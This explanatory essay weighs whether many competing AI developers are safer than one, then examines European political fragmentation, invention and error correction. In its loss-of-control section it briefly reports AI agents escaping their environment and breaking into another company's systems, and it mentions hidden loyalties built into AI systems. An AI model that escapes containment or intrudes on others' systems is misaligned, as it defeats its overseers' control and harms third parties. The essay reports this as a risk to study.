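# Does Competition Among Many Developers Make AI Progress Safer or More Dangerous?

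## What does it mean for competition to make AI safer or more dangerous?

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers, governments and the companies' own staff disagree about whether this competition makes the world safer. Some fear that companies rushing to beat one another will neglect safety, while others fear that a developer without rivals would hold too much power and that nobody could catch its mistakes.

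A *frontier developer* is a company or state project that builds AI systems at or near the highest current capability. Development is *multipolar* when several independent developers work at or near the frontier and none can dictate to the others. It is *concentrated* when one project, or a few under a single authority, controls frontier AI. Development can be concentrated at one level and multipolar at another. If the United States merged its leading AI companies into one project while China's companies continued separately, development would be concentrated within the United States but multipolar globally.

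"Safer" is a relative term, so a world with many developers could be very dangerous and still be safer than a world with one, or be fairly safe and still be more dangerous.

### The frontier in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the leading AI models that the public can use. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score, the Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first with 65 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second with about 62, based on a reported five-point gain over a predecessor that scored 57 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the company's fourth model in seven weeks, has 61 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

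These rankings change quickly. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, led the index on October 27, but three weeks later four other models ranked above it. The order also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but found it weak at software engineering. For the previous round of models, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reported scores of 166 for OpenAI's best model and 164 for Anthropic's on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

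Behind the three leaders, the American field includes xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. China's field is far more crowded. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and the food-delivery company Meituan.

Many of the Chinese models are *open-weight*. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone can download and run the model. The best American models are proprietary, meaning the developer keeps the weights and sells access. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting the days back to when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days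 behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, puts the lag of the leading open models at two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Other measurements make the gap look larger. When Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index in October, with more questions that developers cannot see in advance, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Developers may have tuned their models to the older public questions, but the firm also changed the mix of tests, so the cause is uncertain. The top score has since risen by seven points. The gap is also wide in some dangerous skills. In July 2026, Kimi K3, the predecessor of Moonshot's current model, scored 32.2% in a British and American government test of cyberattack ability,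 while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

It is also unclear how far Chinese developers could have come alone. In a joint report, Republican chairmen in the US Congress found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). The chairmen want tougher measures against China, but if they are even partly right, how fast Chinese developers advance depends partly on how fast American developers do.

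These rankings cover only public models, and the leading companies have stronger ones in-house. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that shortly after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Outsiders therefore do not know how far apart the leading companies are, and the companies may not know either.

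### Number, reward and rules

People who argue about competition in AI often conflate three things: the number of developers, how much a developer gains by arriving first, and whether there are *common rules*, meaning limits or duties that bind all competitors without merging them. Competition is a *race* when the gain from arriving first is large enough that spending time on safety is a real sacrifice.

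Suppose that three developers want to sell a government an AI system to run its power grid. Whoever delivers first wins the whole contract, and no law requires a safety test. A proper test would take three months, so skipping it could decide the winner. Each of the following changes leaves the other two things as they were:

- A fourth developer enters. The contract still goes to whoever delivers first, and there is still no required test. Only the number has changed.
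- The government splits the contract equally among all developers who deliver within a year. There are still three of them and still no required test, but three months of testing now costs a developer little. Only the reward has changed.
- The government keeps the original contract, and a new law makes every developer run the three-month test. The three still race, but nobody can win by skipping the test. Only the rules have changed.

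Evidence about one of these is easy to mistake for evidence about another. For example, an experiment finding that people take more risks when the winner takes everything would be a reason to reduce the reward for winning or to impose a rule, but it would not show that two developers are safer than five.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, tries to separate the number of projects from how much they race. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the valuable work that people do. The paper points out that government regulation could temper a race between Western companies without merging them, and that a merger might not end racing altogether, since teams inside a single project could still race each other.

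In practice, a change in one often changes the others. If the United States merged its AI companies, China might respond by merging its own and speeding up. The world would then have fewer developers, and each might care more about being first.

The size of the lead matters too. A developer six months ahead can spend three months on testing and still arrive first, while one two weeks ahead cannot. Forethought therefore concludes that faster American development now could mean less racing later, because a larger lead would leave more time to slow down at the critical point. But the leader might not use that time. If a country had merged its companies to beat China, its politicians might find it hard to defend a pause, however large the lead.

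Judging by public scores, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google appear to be within weeks of one another, with the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind. If the gaps between unreleased models are similar, an American company faces a greater competitive threat in the short run from its American rivals than from any Chinese company.

### Four kinds of danger

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control), and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. The number of developers matters for loss of control and malicious use. It also matters for two dangers that these categories don't emphasize, war between states and the seizure of power by a few people.

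*Loss of control* means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that acts against their interests. There has been at least one small warning. Axios reported that in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environment set up for them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, after which OpenAI paused part of its frontier work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. A race can raise this danger by leaving less time for safety research and by putting developers that pause at risk of falling behind. But rivals also have reasons to examine one another's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to sell safer products where customers can tell which ones are safer. Forethought calls this a race to the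 top and does not claim to know whether it outweighs the race to the bottom.

*Misuse* means deliberately using AI to do harm, for example in a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. A criminal needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, and each additional developer is another chance to find one. Open-weight models make this worse, since users can strip the safeguards from a copy they run themselves. With more developers, there are also more places where a thief could steal model weights. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, although it would also attract more determined attackers. But competition also gives more people access to good AI, including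 some who defend networks and hospitals.

*War between states* could follow if one government believed that another was about to gain a decisive military advantage through AI. It might strike early or cut off its rival's supplies. The number of developers has no simple effect on this danger. A single project run jointly by rival states would remove much of the motive for war, but a single national project might strengthen it. Forethought mentions that a merged American project could provoke China to blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

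*Seizure of power* means that a small group uses AI to take lasting control of one or more states. Competition protects most clearly against this danger. A project without rivals could keep its best systems for itself, because it would not need to sell them to stay ahead. It could also more easily build in secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies that make an AI system serve particular people, because few outsiders would have the skill to find them. It would probably work closely with a single government, combining two centres of power into one. But a race can also add to the danger, since a hurried developer may not spend the time and money needed to guard against a coup.

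One policy can therefore lower one danger and raise another. Forethought judges that merging the Western projects would probably reduce racing among them but concentrate power further, and that the effects on the race with China and on the theft of model weights are unclear. Two people could accept this assessment and still disagree about the merger because one worries most about losing control of AI and the other about dictatorship.

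### Rivalry between companies and rivalry between countries

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, said he did not want to contribute to a race between that company and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Axios reported both remarks in one article, but a race between companies requires different remedies from a race between countries.

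Anthropic and OpenAI are subject to the same laws. Congress could require the same tests of both, and a court could punish either one for cheating. No authority has that power over both the United States and China, so any rule that binds them must rest on agreement and on each side's ability to check what the other is doing. The stakes also differ, because a company that falls behind loses customers and perhaps its independence, while a government that falls behind may fear for the country's security. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter.

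Rivalry between companies is hard to separate from rivalry between countries, because countries compete largely through their companies. According to Gul, Chinese developers compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign ones. The House Committee on Homeland Security nonetheless describes the release of open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. On that account, a Chinese company that publishes a model is both trying to win users from domestic rivals and serving its government's aims abroad.

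A remedy for one rivalry may not affect the other. A merger of the American companies would end the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic but not the one with China. A treaty between the American and Chinese governments could limit what either country builds while companies in both kept competing within the limit.

### Three views

Some people think many developers are safer than one, because independent rivals limit each other's power and expose each other's mistakes. Some of them cite European history, in which many rival states may have invented more than unified empires did.

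Others think a single project would be safer because, without a close rival, it could spend as much time on safety as it needed, and it would have only one set of secrets to guard.

People who hold the remaining view want many developers under common rules, so that rivals keep checking one another but none can gain by neglecting safety. Axios reports that some AI executives and researchers now ask for restraint across the whole field, which is close to this position. Forethought leans the same way, though without much confidence. Its best guess is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, and it thinks governments could regulate the worst effects of a race between separate projects.

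## Did political division make Europe more inventive?

People who think that many AI developers are safer than one sometimes point to European history. After the western Roman Empire collapsed in the fifth century, nobody managed to rebuild it, and rival states shared the continent. China also broke apart several times, but each time a new dynasty eventually reunited it. Europe went on to produce the Scientific Revolution of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and the Industrial Revolution, which began in eighteenth-century Britain. Many historians and economists think that *political fragmentation*, the division of a region among many independent states, helped make both possible.

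### From Hume to Scheidel

The idea is about as old as the Industrial Revolution. In *Of the Jealousy of Trade*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued against people who resented their neighbours' prosperity. He wrote that rivalry between nations "serves rather to keep industry alive in all of them". He thought only a country like the Dutch Republic, which lived by carrying and brokering other people's goods, had reason to fear its neighbours' improvement.

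Edward Gibbon, in his history of Rome's decline, counted twelve kingdoms and three notable republics in the Europe of the 1780s, along with many smaller states. He thought that in peacetime knowledge and industry were "accelerated by the emulation of so many active rivals", and that mutual fear and shame restrained tyrants. Immanuel Kant argued in 1784 that a state which neglected its people's learning would lose power to its neighbours, so even a selfish ruler had a reason to tolerate learning.

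The economic historian Eric Jones turned these remarks into an explanation of world history. In *The European Miracle* (1981), he asked why sustained growth began in Europe and not in Asia, and gave much of the credit to what he called the states system. Another economic historian, Joel Mokyr, wrote in a VoxEU column that scholars now seem to agree that division did great harm through war, trade barriers and failures to coordinate, but that its benefits were larger in the very long run. The political scientist Gary Cox read the same literature and found no agreement on whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

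Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) attributed Europe's political division to geography. As *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) summarises his argument, Europe was harder to conquer than China because it had an indented coastline, large islands close enough to threaten the mainland, and high mountains and dense forests that cut it into pieces. China had a smooth coastline and none of these other barriers.

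Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016) mainly describes a market for ideas, in which European thinkers competed to persuade one another and which no single ruler could close. Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) treats the Roman Empire's failure to return as Europe's great stroke of luck. He argues that empires brought peace and some trade, but their elites lived off the existing economy and had little reason to let anyone disrupt it. He also gives more weight than Mokyr to military competition as a source of new institutions.

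### How rivalry could produce inventions

These writers rely on three mechanisms. One is that rulers compete for talent and revenue. Merchants pay taxes, while scholars and artisans bring skills and prestige. If they can leave, a ruler who overtaxes or bullies them risks losing them, so he has a reason to offer better terms.

Cox worked out the logic for tolls. Suppose moving a load of cloth between two cities costs a merchant 10 coins over one mountain pass and 14 over another. A king who holds both passes can charge whatever toll raises the most money. If a different prince holds the second pass and is willing to charge almost nothing, the king can charge about 4 coins before merchants switch to the other pass. If merchants also fear that the king will seize their goods, and would pay 2 coins to avoid that risk, he can charge only about 2.

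Something similar happened around 1300. The counts of Savoy gained more control over the Alpine passes, and the French king took over Champagne, whose fairs were Europe's main market for textiles. Both raised their fees. The Venetians and Genoese responded by improving their galleys enough to reach Bruges by sea. The Count of Savoy cut his tolls in 1295 and again in 1300 to win the Italians back, but the sea route kept getting safer and faster, and by 1350 the fairs had effectively ended.

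Competition between states lowers tolls only when they control alternative routes. When they control successive stretches of the same route, merchants have to pay every one of them, as they paid the robber barons along the Rhine in the thirteenth century. More states can therefore lower or raise tolls, depending on where the borders run.

Scholars could also choose where to work. Juan Luis Vives, a humanist born in Valencia, studied in Paris, spent most of his life in Flanders and tutored Henry VIII's daughter in England. Mokyr (2005) argued in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* that such movement helped make the Enlightenment possible, because no ruler could control thinkers who could leave.

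Princes also founded universities, which gave scholars places to go. They wanted to train their own officials and outshine one another (Cabello, 2026, *Divided into progress!*). Within a single state, an established university could often block new ones. Pavia, for example, secured the right to remain the only university in the duchy of Milan.

States also copy neighbours that succeed. When one government tries something new and gains trade or wins wars, neighbours that want to keep up adopt it too, including some that would never have taken the risk themselves. Mokyr's examples range from Peter the Great's reforms in Russia to the American panic of 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Diamond, whom Cabello quotes, argued that printing, cannon and small firearms were each neglected or opposed in parts of Europe, then spread from the places that had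 adopted them.

The remaining mechanism is that division allows many independent attempts. In Diamond's best-known example, Columbus found a royal sponsor on his fifth try. Suppose each ruler has a 10% chance of backing a strange project. If ten rulers decide independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if all ten listen to the same advisers, they will mostly give the same answer, and the chance stays close to 10%.

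The extra attempts may be unwise. The experts who turned Columbus down were right that Asia was much farther away than he believed, and he survived because he reached a continent that neither he nor they knew about. Still, Diamond argued that a unified empire lets a single court stop a whole line of work, as China's did when it ended its ocean voyages in the fifteenth century.

Copying partly conflicts with independent experimentation. States that all quickly imitate the current leader end up trying the same thing, but without any imitation, good ideas don't spread. Researchers who simulate how groups accumulate know-how have found that, for a given total population, an intermediate degree of separation between groups works best.

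### Why Europe stayed divided

An obvious problem with Diamond's geographic explanation is that China is more mountainous than Europe. About a third of China's traditional farming regions lie above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues built a simulation to test whether geography could still explain why Europe was divided and China was unified.

They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. In 1000 BCE every hexagon is a separate state. The simulation then runs for 500 rounds of five years each, ending in 1500 CE. In each round, a hexagon may come into conflict with a neighbour, and fertile land is likelier to attract a fight. When state *i* and state *j* go to war, the chance that *i* wins is

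*Yᵢ* / (*Yᵢ* + *Yⱼ*) × 1 / (1 + *G*)

Here *Y* is the total productivity of a state's land, and *G* measures how much terrain and climate hinder conquest. On flat land with a mild climate, *G* is zero and one side always wins. In very rugged country *G* is about 2, so two equally strong states each win one-sixth of their wars against each other, and two-thirds of those wars change nothing. The winner takes only the disputed hexagon. Border hexagons occasionally secede, and large states with long frontiers lose them more often.

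The team measured how unified a region was by adding up the squares of each state's share of the land. A region held by one state scores 1, and a region split equally among five states scores 0.2. Across 30 runs, China's average score passed 0.5 after about 300 rounds and approached 1 by the end, when Europe's was still about 0.2.

The team then removed geographical differences to see which ones mattered. Without mountains, seas or harsh climates, China still unified first, because its best farmland lies close together. When all land was equally fertile, Europe's mountains and seas still kept it divided. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when both differences were removed. Where the mountains are therefore matters more than how many there are. Europe's mountains separate Spain and Italy from France, while China's lie mostly south and west of its northern plain.

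Outcomes still vary from run to run, and the basic version of the model never produces a Roman Empire. But when the simulation started from the map of 250 CE, with Rome still dominant and China split into three kingdoms, Europe became less unified over time and China became more unified. In runs where Rome fell, no successor restored its empire.

The simulation does not include invention, and the researchers deliberately left out any effect of division on economic growth. Their results therefore support Diamond's claim that geography kept Europe divided, but provide no evidence that division made Europe inventive. Without adjustments, the model also predicts large states in sub-Saharan Africa, Argentina and the eastern United States that did not exist.

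Other scholars emphasize politics. *Why Was Central Europe Characterized by Political Fragmentation?* (Doucette 2024) finds that the Holy Roman Empire was about as divided as other European states until Emperor Frederick II died in 1250 and his dynasty fell. Local autonomy in imperial lands then rose sharply and stayed higher until the modern period. *Tilly Goes to Church* attributes much of this division to the medieval papacy and argues that it deliberately splintered its rivals' power through alliances, proxy wars and crusades.

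How much we can infer from Europe's political division depends on what caused it. If mountains divided Europe and had little other effect on science, then a link between division and invention is probably causal. The link is harder to interpret if the Church divided Europe, because the Church also ran schools and kept Latin in use, which could have affected invention too.

### What the records of cities and scholars show

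Cox looked for effects of political division on trade. He used population figures for 1,033 cities across Europe and Asia between 600 and 1800 to measure how closely each city's growth tracked that of other cities, giving nearer ones more weight. He reasoned that cities which trade freely tend to grow together, while an imperial capital that supports itself by commanding resources does not help the cities around it grow. For instance, London's population between 1200 and 1800 predicts the populations of other English cities, but Istanbul's does not predict those of other cities in Anatolia.

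Cox found no region where cities reliably grew together before 1100. After 1200, they did so only in western Europe, once he had allowed for shocks that hit a whole region. Parliaments seem to have been important. A city became about 50% more sensitive to growth in nearby cities when its realm acquired a parliament, and in the four countries where he compared strong parliaments with weak ones, cities clearly grew together only under parliaments that controlled taxes. Cities ruled by princes without parliaments also responded to growth in nearby parliamentary cities, which suggests that their rulers had to match the terms offered there.

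Cox concludes that division and parliaments worked together. Division let merchants go elsewhere, and a parliament let them resist a new toll without leaving. But Cox does not measure invention. His evidence concerns trade, which he infers from city sizes recorded once a century.

A newer study complicates the story about mobile talent. Delabastita, Hoste and Maes (2026), in *Political fragmentation and the spatial allocation of human capital*, traced notable academics, artists, clergy, inventors and merchants who were born in one European region and died in another between 1500 and 1800. After adjusting for distance and population, they found 172% more migration between regions in the same realm than between those in different realms. Borders became a bigger obstacle over time, even as people moved more.

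Regions on either side of a border may also differ in language or landscape, so the economists looked at what happened when borders moved. They compared pairs of regions that had just joined the same realm with similar pairs that remained apart. Beforehand, migration had followed the same trend in both groups. A century after the change, migration was about 90% higher in the pairs that had joined, relative to the earlier level in the pairs that remained apart.

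These movements affected urban growth. A region with 10% more of these notable people had about 2% more growth, but the effect did not appear for nobles, soldiers and statesmen. On this evidence, Europe's borders kept some talented people away from places where they would have done more good.

That weakens the argument from mobility, though less than it may seem. A ruler who fears losing his scholars may treat them well enough that they stay, and then the data contain no move. The method also misses people who worked in several countries but returned home before they died. Because the study compares parts of Europe with one another, it cannot show how a single European empire would have treated its scholars.

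Cabello comes closest to testing the main claim. He estimated the number of notable intellectuals and artists per head in European cities from 1100 to 1900, and measured how many states shared the land within 100 to 500 kilometres of each city. He controlled for each city's population, location, language, country and earlier creativity. Cities in more divided zones gained more creative people in times of religious peace and lost fewer in times of conflict. The pattern holds for the wider system of states around a city but not for its immediate surroundings, as one would expect if the benefit came from having other states to go to.

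Cabello also looks at the early sixteenth century, when a series of dynastic accidents left the Habsburg Charles V ruling Spain, the Low Countries, Austria and much of Italy. Creativity then slowed. But the Reformation broke out at the same time, and Cabello himself attributes the slowdown to religious conflict, so it is hard to say how a large but tolerant empire would have affected creativity. He also measures fame by the length of a person's Wikipedia articles, which partly reflects what modern readers find interesting.

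### Divided regions that did not take off

Political division alone does not seem to have been enough to start the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr concedes that the Indian subcontinent and the Middle East were divided for much of their history, and Africa even more so, without anything comparable happening there.

One possible answer is that the size of the states matters. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues point out that Europe settled into medium-sized states, while Southeast Asia had many tiny and fragile ones. That might explain Southeast Asia, but it does not explain India, where several Hindu kingdoms on the southern Deccan plateau were strong enough to resist the Muslim empires of the north.

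China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) poses the opposite problem for the fragmentation thesis. It was a large empire with a central bureaucracy and probably the most inventive society of its time. Its people developed movable type, gunpowder weapons and paper money, and its sailors navigated by compass. Defenders of the thesis can reply that the Song never ruled all of China's historical territory and faced powerful rival states to the north. But the Song economy also benefited from a huge internal market, which a more divided China would have lacked.

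Later events fit the thesis better. The first Ming emperor, who came to power in 1368, destroyed the merchant families of the lower Yangzi, banned sea travel and regulated much of the remaining economy in detail. Chinese merchants had no neighbouring Chinese state to move to. According to Diamond, China later abandoned advanced clocks and a water-driven spinning machine. Some historians reject this way of comparing Europe with Asia. Mokyr reports in *Enduring Riddle* that one of them, Jack Goldstone, found it embarrassing even to repeat beliefs that Diamond still held.

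Goldstone belongs to the California school, which argues that the richest parts of China kept pace with Europe until the eighteenth century. If they are right, the thesis has a problem with timing, because Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years by then. Cox thinks the divergence was slower, with about three centuries between the spread of parliaments and a detectable lead in income, and another three before the lead grew dramatically. He blames the delay partly on war and on rulers who suppressed parliaments when they could. Even on his dates, Europe was divided long before the supposed benefits appeared, so something else must have changed.

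Small markets are another difficulty for the idea that division encouraged invention. In 1769 the manufacturer Matthew Boulton told James Watt that making his steam engine for only three counties was not worthwhile, but that making it "for all the world" was. Developing an engine takes the same work and money however many people buy it, and so does writing a treatise on astronomy. If each European inventor had been able to reach only his own small country, division would have discouraged such work.

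### A shared community of scholars

Mokyr answers that Europe was divided politically but not intellectually. Educated people in every country read Latin, and the Church had long connected them across borders. From the fifteenth century, printing and better postal services let them exchange ideas much faster. They called their community the *Republic of Letters*. An author in a small state could therefore write for the whole continent, and an author whom one ruler censored could often publish under another.

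*Flora, Cosmos, Salvatio* (De la Croix, Scebba and Zanardello, 2026) counts more than 350 academic institutions and over 100,000 scholars in Europe between 1000 and 1800, and treats them as a single academic community.

Members followed rules that made the competition useful. They were supposed to publish their findings, and anyone could challenge an established authority. When the English physician William Harvey argued that blood circulates around the body, "all the schools of Europe murmured" against him, as a fellow doctor recalled fifty years later, before leading physicians confirmed that he was right. Scholars across Europe thus heard about and tested discoveries made in any one country. In Mokyr's view, this gave Europe the advantages of both a large market for ideas and competing states.

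The reply addresses the problem of small markets well for books, but less well for machines, because sellers still had to move them across borders and pay tolls. It is also a weaker explanation of why India and the Middle East turned out differently, since both had scholarly languages and travelling scholars of their own. Settling the matter would require comparing their scholarly networks with Europe's as carefully as economists have begun to compare European cities with one another.

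Other conditions probably contributed. In *On the Birth of Science as We Know It*, the economic historian DeLong (2026) describes printing networks as one of several forces that strengthened each other. Rival elites increased the rewards for being right, craftsmen supplied instruments that encouraged experiments, religious opinion often favoured studying nature, and institutions made reliable knowledge easier to obtain and maintain. Together, he argues, these forces turned European science from a brief flowering into "a going concern". Mokyr also stresses instruments, namely the microscope, the telescope and the barometer, all developed in the early seventeenth century, which let people check old beliefs for themselves.

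### How much division explains

Nobody can quantify how much political division contributed to Europe's inventiveness. Sustained industrial growth began once and then spread, so any comparison between Europe and the rest of the world has one success and several failures, and Europe differed from the other regions in many ways at once. Cabello's comparison of European cities avoids that problem, but all of his cities belonged to the same scholarly community, so his results show at most what division adds where such a community already exists.

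Division probably did more to keep invention going than to start it. Song China shows that a large empire could be highly inventive, and the early Ming shows how much damage one government could then do. In Europe, a ruler who turned against merchants or scholars damaged only his own country, and invention could continue in others. Cabello's finding that divided zones lost fewer creative people in bad times is consistent with this.

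This protection depended on the competing states surviving. Ancient China also had competing states, during the Warring States period, and their philosophers disagreed as freely as any in Europe. That period ended in 221 BCE, when Qin conquered the last of the other states. The protection also required borders that people, books and goods could cross, and it worked better where parliaments limited what rulers could take. Europe met these conditions partly by luck. Mokyr himself thinks that if a few wars or political struggles had gone the other way, conservative forces might have won and the growth of science might have stopped.

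## Did rival states correct one another's errors?

Apart from any effect on invention, political division may have helped Europe correct its rulers' mistakes. *Error correction* means noticing that a policy, belief or design is wrong and replacing it. This may matter more for AI safety than invention does, because people who oppose having a single developer worry that nobody would catch its mistakes.

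When one state makes a mistake, its rivals can keep a better practice alive. They can also get that state to change, by setting an example or attracting its people. Europe's rival states were much better at preserving better practices than at getting one another to change.

### The Ming fleets and Columbus

Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming court sent seven fleets under the admiral Zheng He into the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. According to Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources*, he had hundreds of ships and many thousands of men, while Columbus had three ships and about 90 men. The court then ended the voyages, and officials broke up the ocean-going ships or converted them into boats that could not sail the deep sea.

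In Diamond's comparison with Columbus, as *What if the eunuchs won?* summarises it, the Chinese decision became irreversible because the country lost the shipyards that could have built ships to prove the decision wrong. In Europe, rulers who had missed the chance to sponsor Columbus could see what Spain had gained. Columbus's brother had approached Henry VII of England without result, but in 1496 Henry licensed John Cabot to explore the Atlantic.

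One problem with the comparison is that the court changed its mind repeatedly. In 1421, after fire destroyed three new palace halls, the Yongle emperor asked his officials for criticism and halted the voyages. He later jailed some of the critics and restarted the voyages in 1424. His son stopped them that same year, and his grandson sent out the seventh fleet in 1431. The voyages ended for good only after 1435, when the new emperor was eight years old and the officials were in charge.

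The officials also had good reasons to oppose the voyages. Yongle was building a new capital, rebuilding the Grand Canal and fighting wars on two frontiers. The voyages let him draw money and goods from the treasury through the palace eunuchs and keep the income for his own projects. His government covered the cost by printing money and raising levies. The officials thought they were correcting a ruler's error, and they may have been right, in which case a unified state corrected itself.

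Chinese merchants also kept sailing. The court had already banned private voyages while its own fleets were at sea. After those fleets were gone, smuggling grew, and many coastal officials tolerated it or took part. In 1567 the court legalized private overseas trade.

Backing Columbus was also not clearly the right decision, except from Spain's point of view. His voyages brought epidemics, conquest and forced labour to the peoples of the Americas.

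A narrower version of Diamond's argument survives these objections. When the Ming court gave up its ocean-going fleet, no other Chinese state kept one, and no rival power was sending out fleets that might have made the court reconsider. Portuguese ships did not reach the Chinese coast until the 1510s.

### Catholic censorship and Italian science

Catholic censorship is a better test, because economists have estimated the damage. In 1559 Pope Paul IV issued the first long Roman list of forbidden books, which became known as the Index. Pope Clement VII had liked Copernicus's theory that the Earth orbits the Sun when he heard about it in 1533, but in 1616 the Church condemned the theory as absurd and heretical. It kept Copernicus's work on the Index for more than two centuries.

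*Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) studies scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. It counts each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions, and checks whether the Church had banned any of them. In 1470–1539, the median published scholar in Italy had 93 publications, compared with 77 in Britain and Ireland. By 1680–1749, the median had fallen to 27 in Italy and risen to 137 in Britain and Ireland.

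At first the Church mostly banned leading authors. Among scholars of 1470–1539, the median censored author had about 13 times as many publications as the median scholar overall. By 1680–1749 the ratio had fallen to about six. Blasutto and de la Croix think many of the most able scholars had moved to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, gave up mathematics for Church law.

To separate censorship from Italy's other troubles, the two economists built a model in which each generation learns from the books left by the previous one. Some books comply with Church doctrine, and others are revolutionary. Without censorship, revolutionary knowledge develops according to

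*k*ₜ₊₁ = (1 + *ν*) × *m*ₜ × *μ*ₜ₊₁ × *k*ₜ

Here *k* is the average usefulness of revolutionary books, *m* is the share of printers who produce them, *μ* is the number of books a person can buy in a lifetime, and *ν* measures how much new ideas add. Printers choose which kind of book to produce partly by comparing quality.

The effects of a ban therefore build up over time. Authors have fewer revolutionary books to learn from, so they write worse ones. More printers then switch to compliant books, which leaves the next generation with even fewer revolutionary books to learn from.

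The model fits the data best if the Church suppressed 18% of revolutionary books. That was enough to reduce the share of revolutionary authors from 52% in the early sixteenth century to 29% by the early eighteenth. Without censorship, the share would have reached 62%.

Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher in 1680–1749, with a range of 27% to 59% under different assumptions. The average would have been 6.0 instead of 4.2. Because the measure is a logarithm, this means about six times as many publications for a typical scholar. About half of the effect came from talented people moving into compliant work. By comparison, if Italian incomes had not fallen, the average logarithm would have been only 12% higher.

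These estimates depend heavily on the model, and some of the damage attributed to censorship may have had other causes. Counting later editions also favours authors whom later readers happened to like. But the model roughly reproduced Britain's rise when the economists started it from Britain's lower initial level and removed censorship.

Rome struggled to enforce its book bans outside Italy. Other states had their own lists of banned books, but apart from Spain they generally enforced them less strictly. Mokyr describes in a VoxEU column how authors took advantage of this. Smugglers carried Galileo's banned work out of Italy, and publishers in Strasbourg and Leiden printed it in the 1630s. Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam put "Hamburg" on a title page to mislead the censors.

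Rival states therefore kept the new science alive, but for a very long time they did not get the Church to change its policy. Borders also gave little protection within Italy. Venice, Tuscany, the Papal States, Spanish-ruled Naples and others divided the peninsula, yet Blasutto and de la Croix find that censorship affected all its regions fairly evenly. The Church's authority crossed those borders, so Italy had fewer independent censorship policies than it had states.

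### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

In the 1920s, Soviet scientists were among the world's leaders in genetics. The plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov collected seeds in about 50 countries, and foreign geneticists came to work in the Soviet Union. Stalin's forced collectivization of farms then caused a crisis in agriculture, and the government demanded quick results. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist, promised to deliver them. He rejected statistics and later denied that genes exist.

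*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how Trofim Lysenko gained power. His best-known technique was vernalization, chilling the seeds of winter crops and sowing them in spring. In 1929 experts called it promising but advised thorough testing first, but in 1931 the Soviet government ordered its immediate use. By 1935 it had proved impractical and sometimes harmful, because fewer of the treated seeds sprouted. Lysenko blamed the failure on enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin.

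In the purges of 1936–1938, the state shot 12 of the 52 members of the Soviet agricultural academy. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. Some biologists still taught genetics and criticised Lysenko until August 1948, when he denounced the subject at a meeting of the academy. At the end of the meeting, he announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report (Lysenko, 1948, *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science*). Genetics did not return to Soviet teaching and research until after 1964, when Nikita Khrushchev, another of Lysenko's supporters, lost power.

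While the Soviet Union banned genetics, research continued elsewhere, and in 1953 two researchers in Cambridge worked out the structure of DNA. When Soviet biologists could study genetics openly again, they could learn from the work done abroad.

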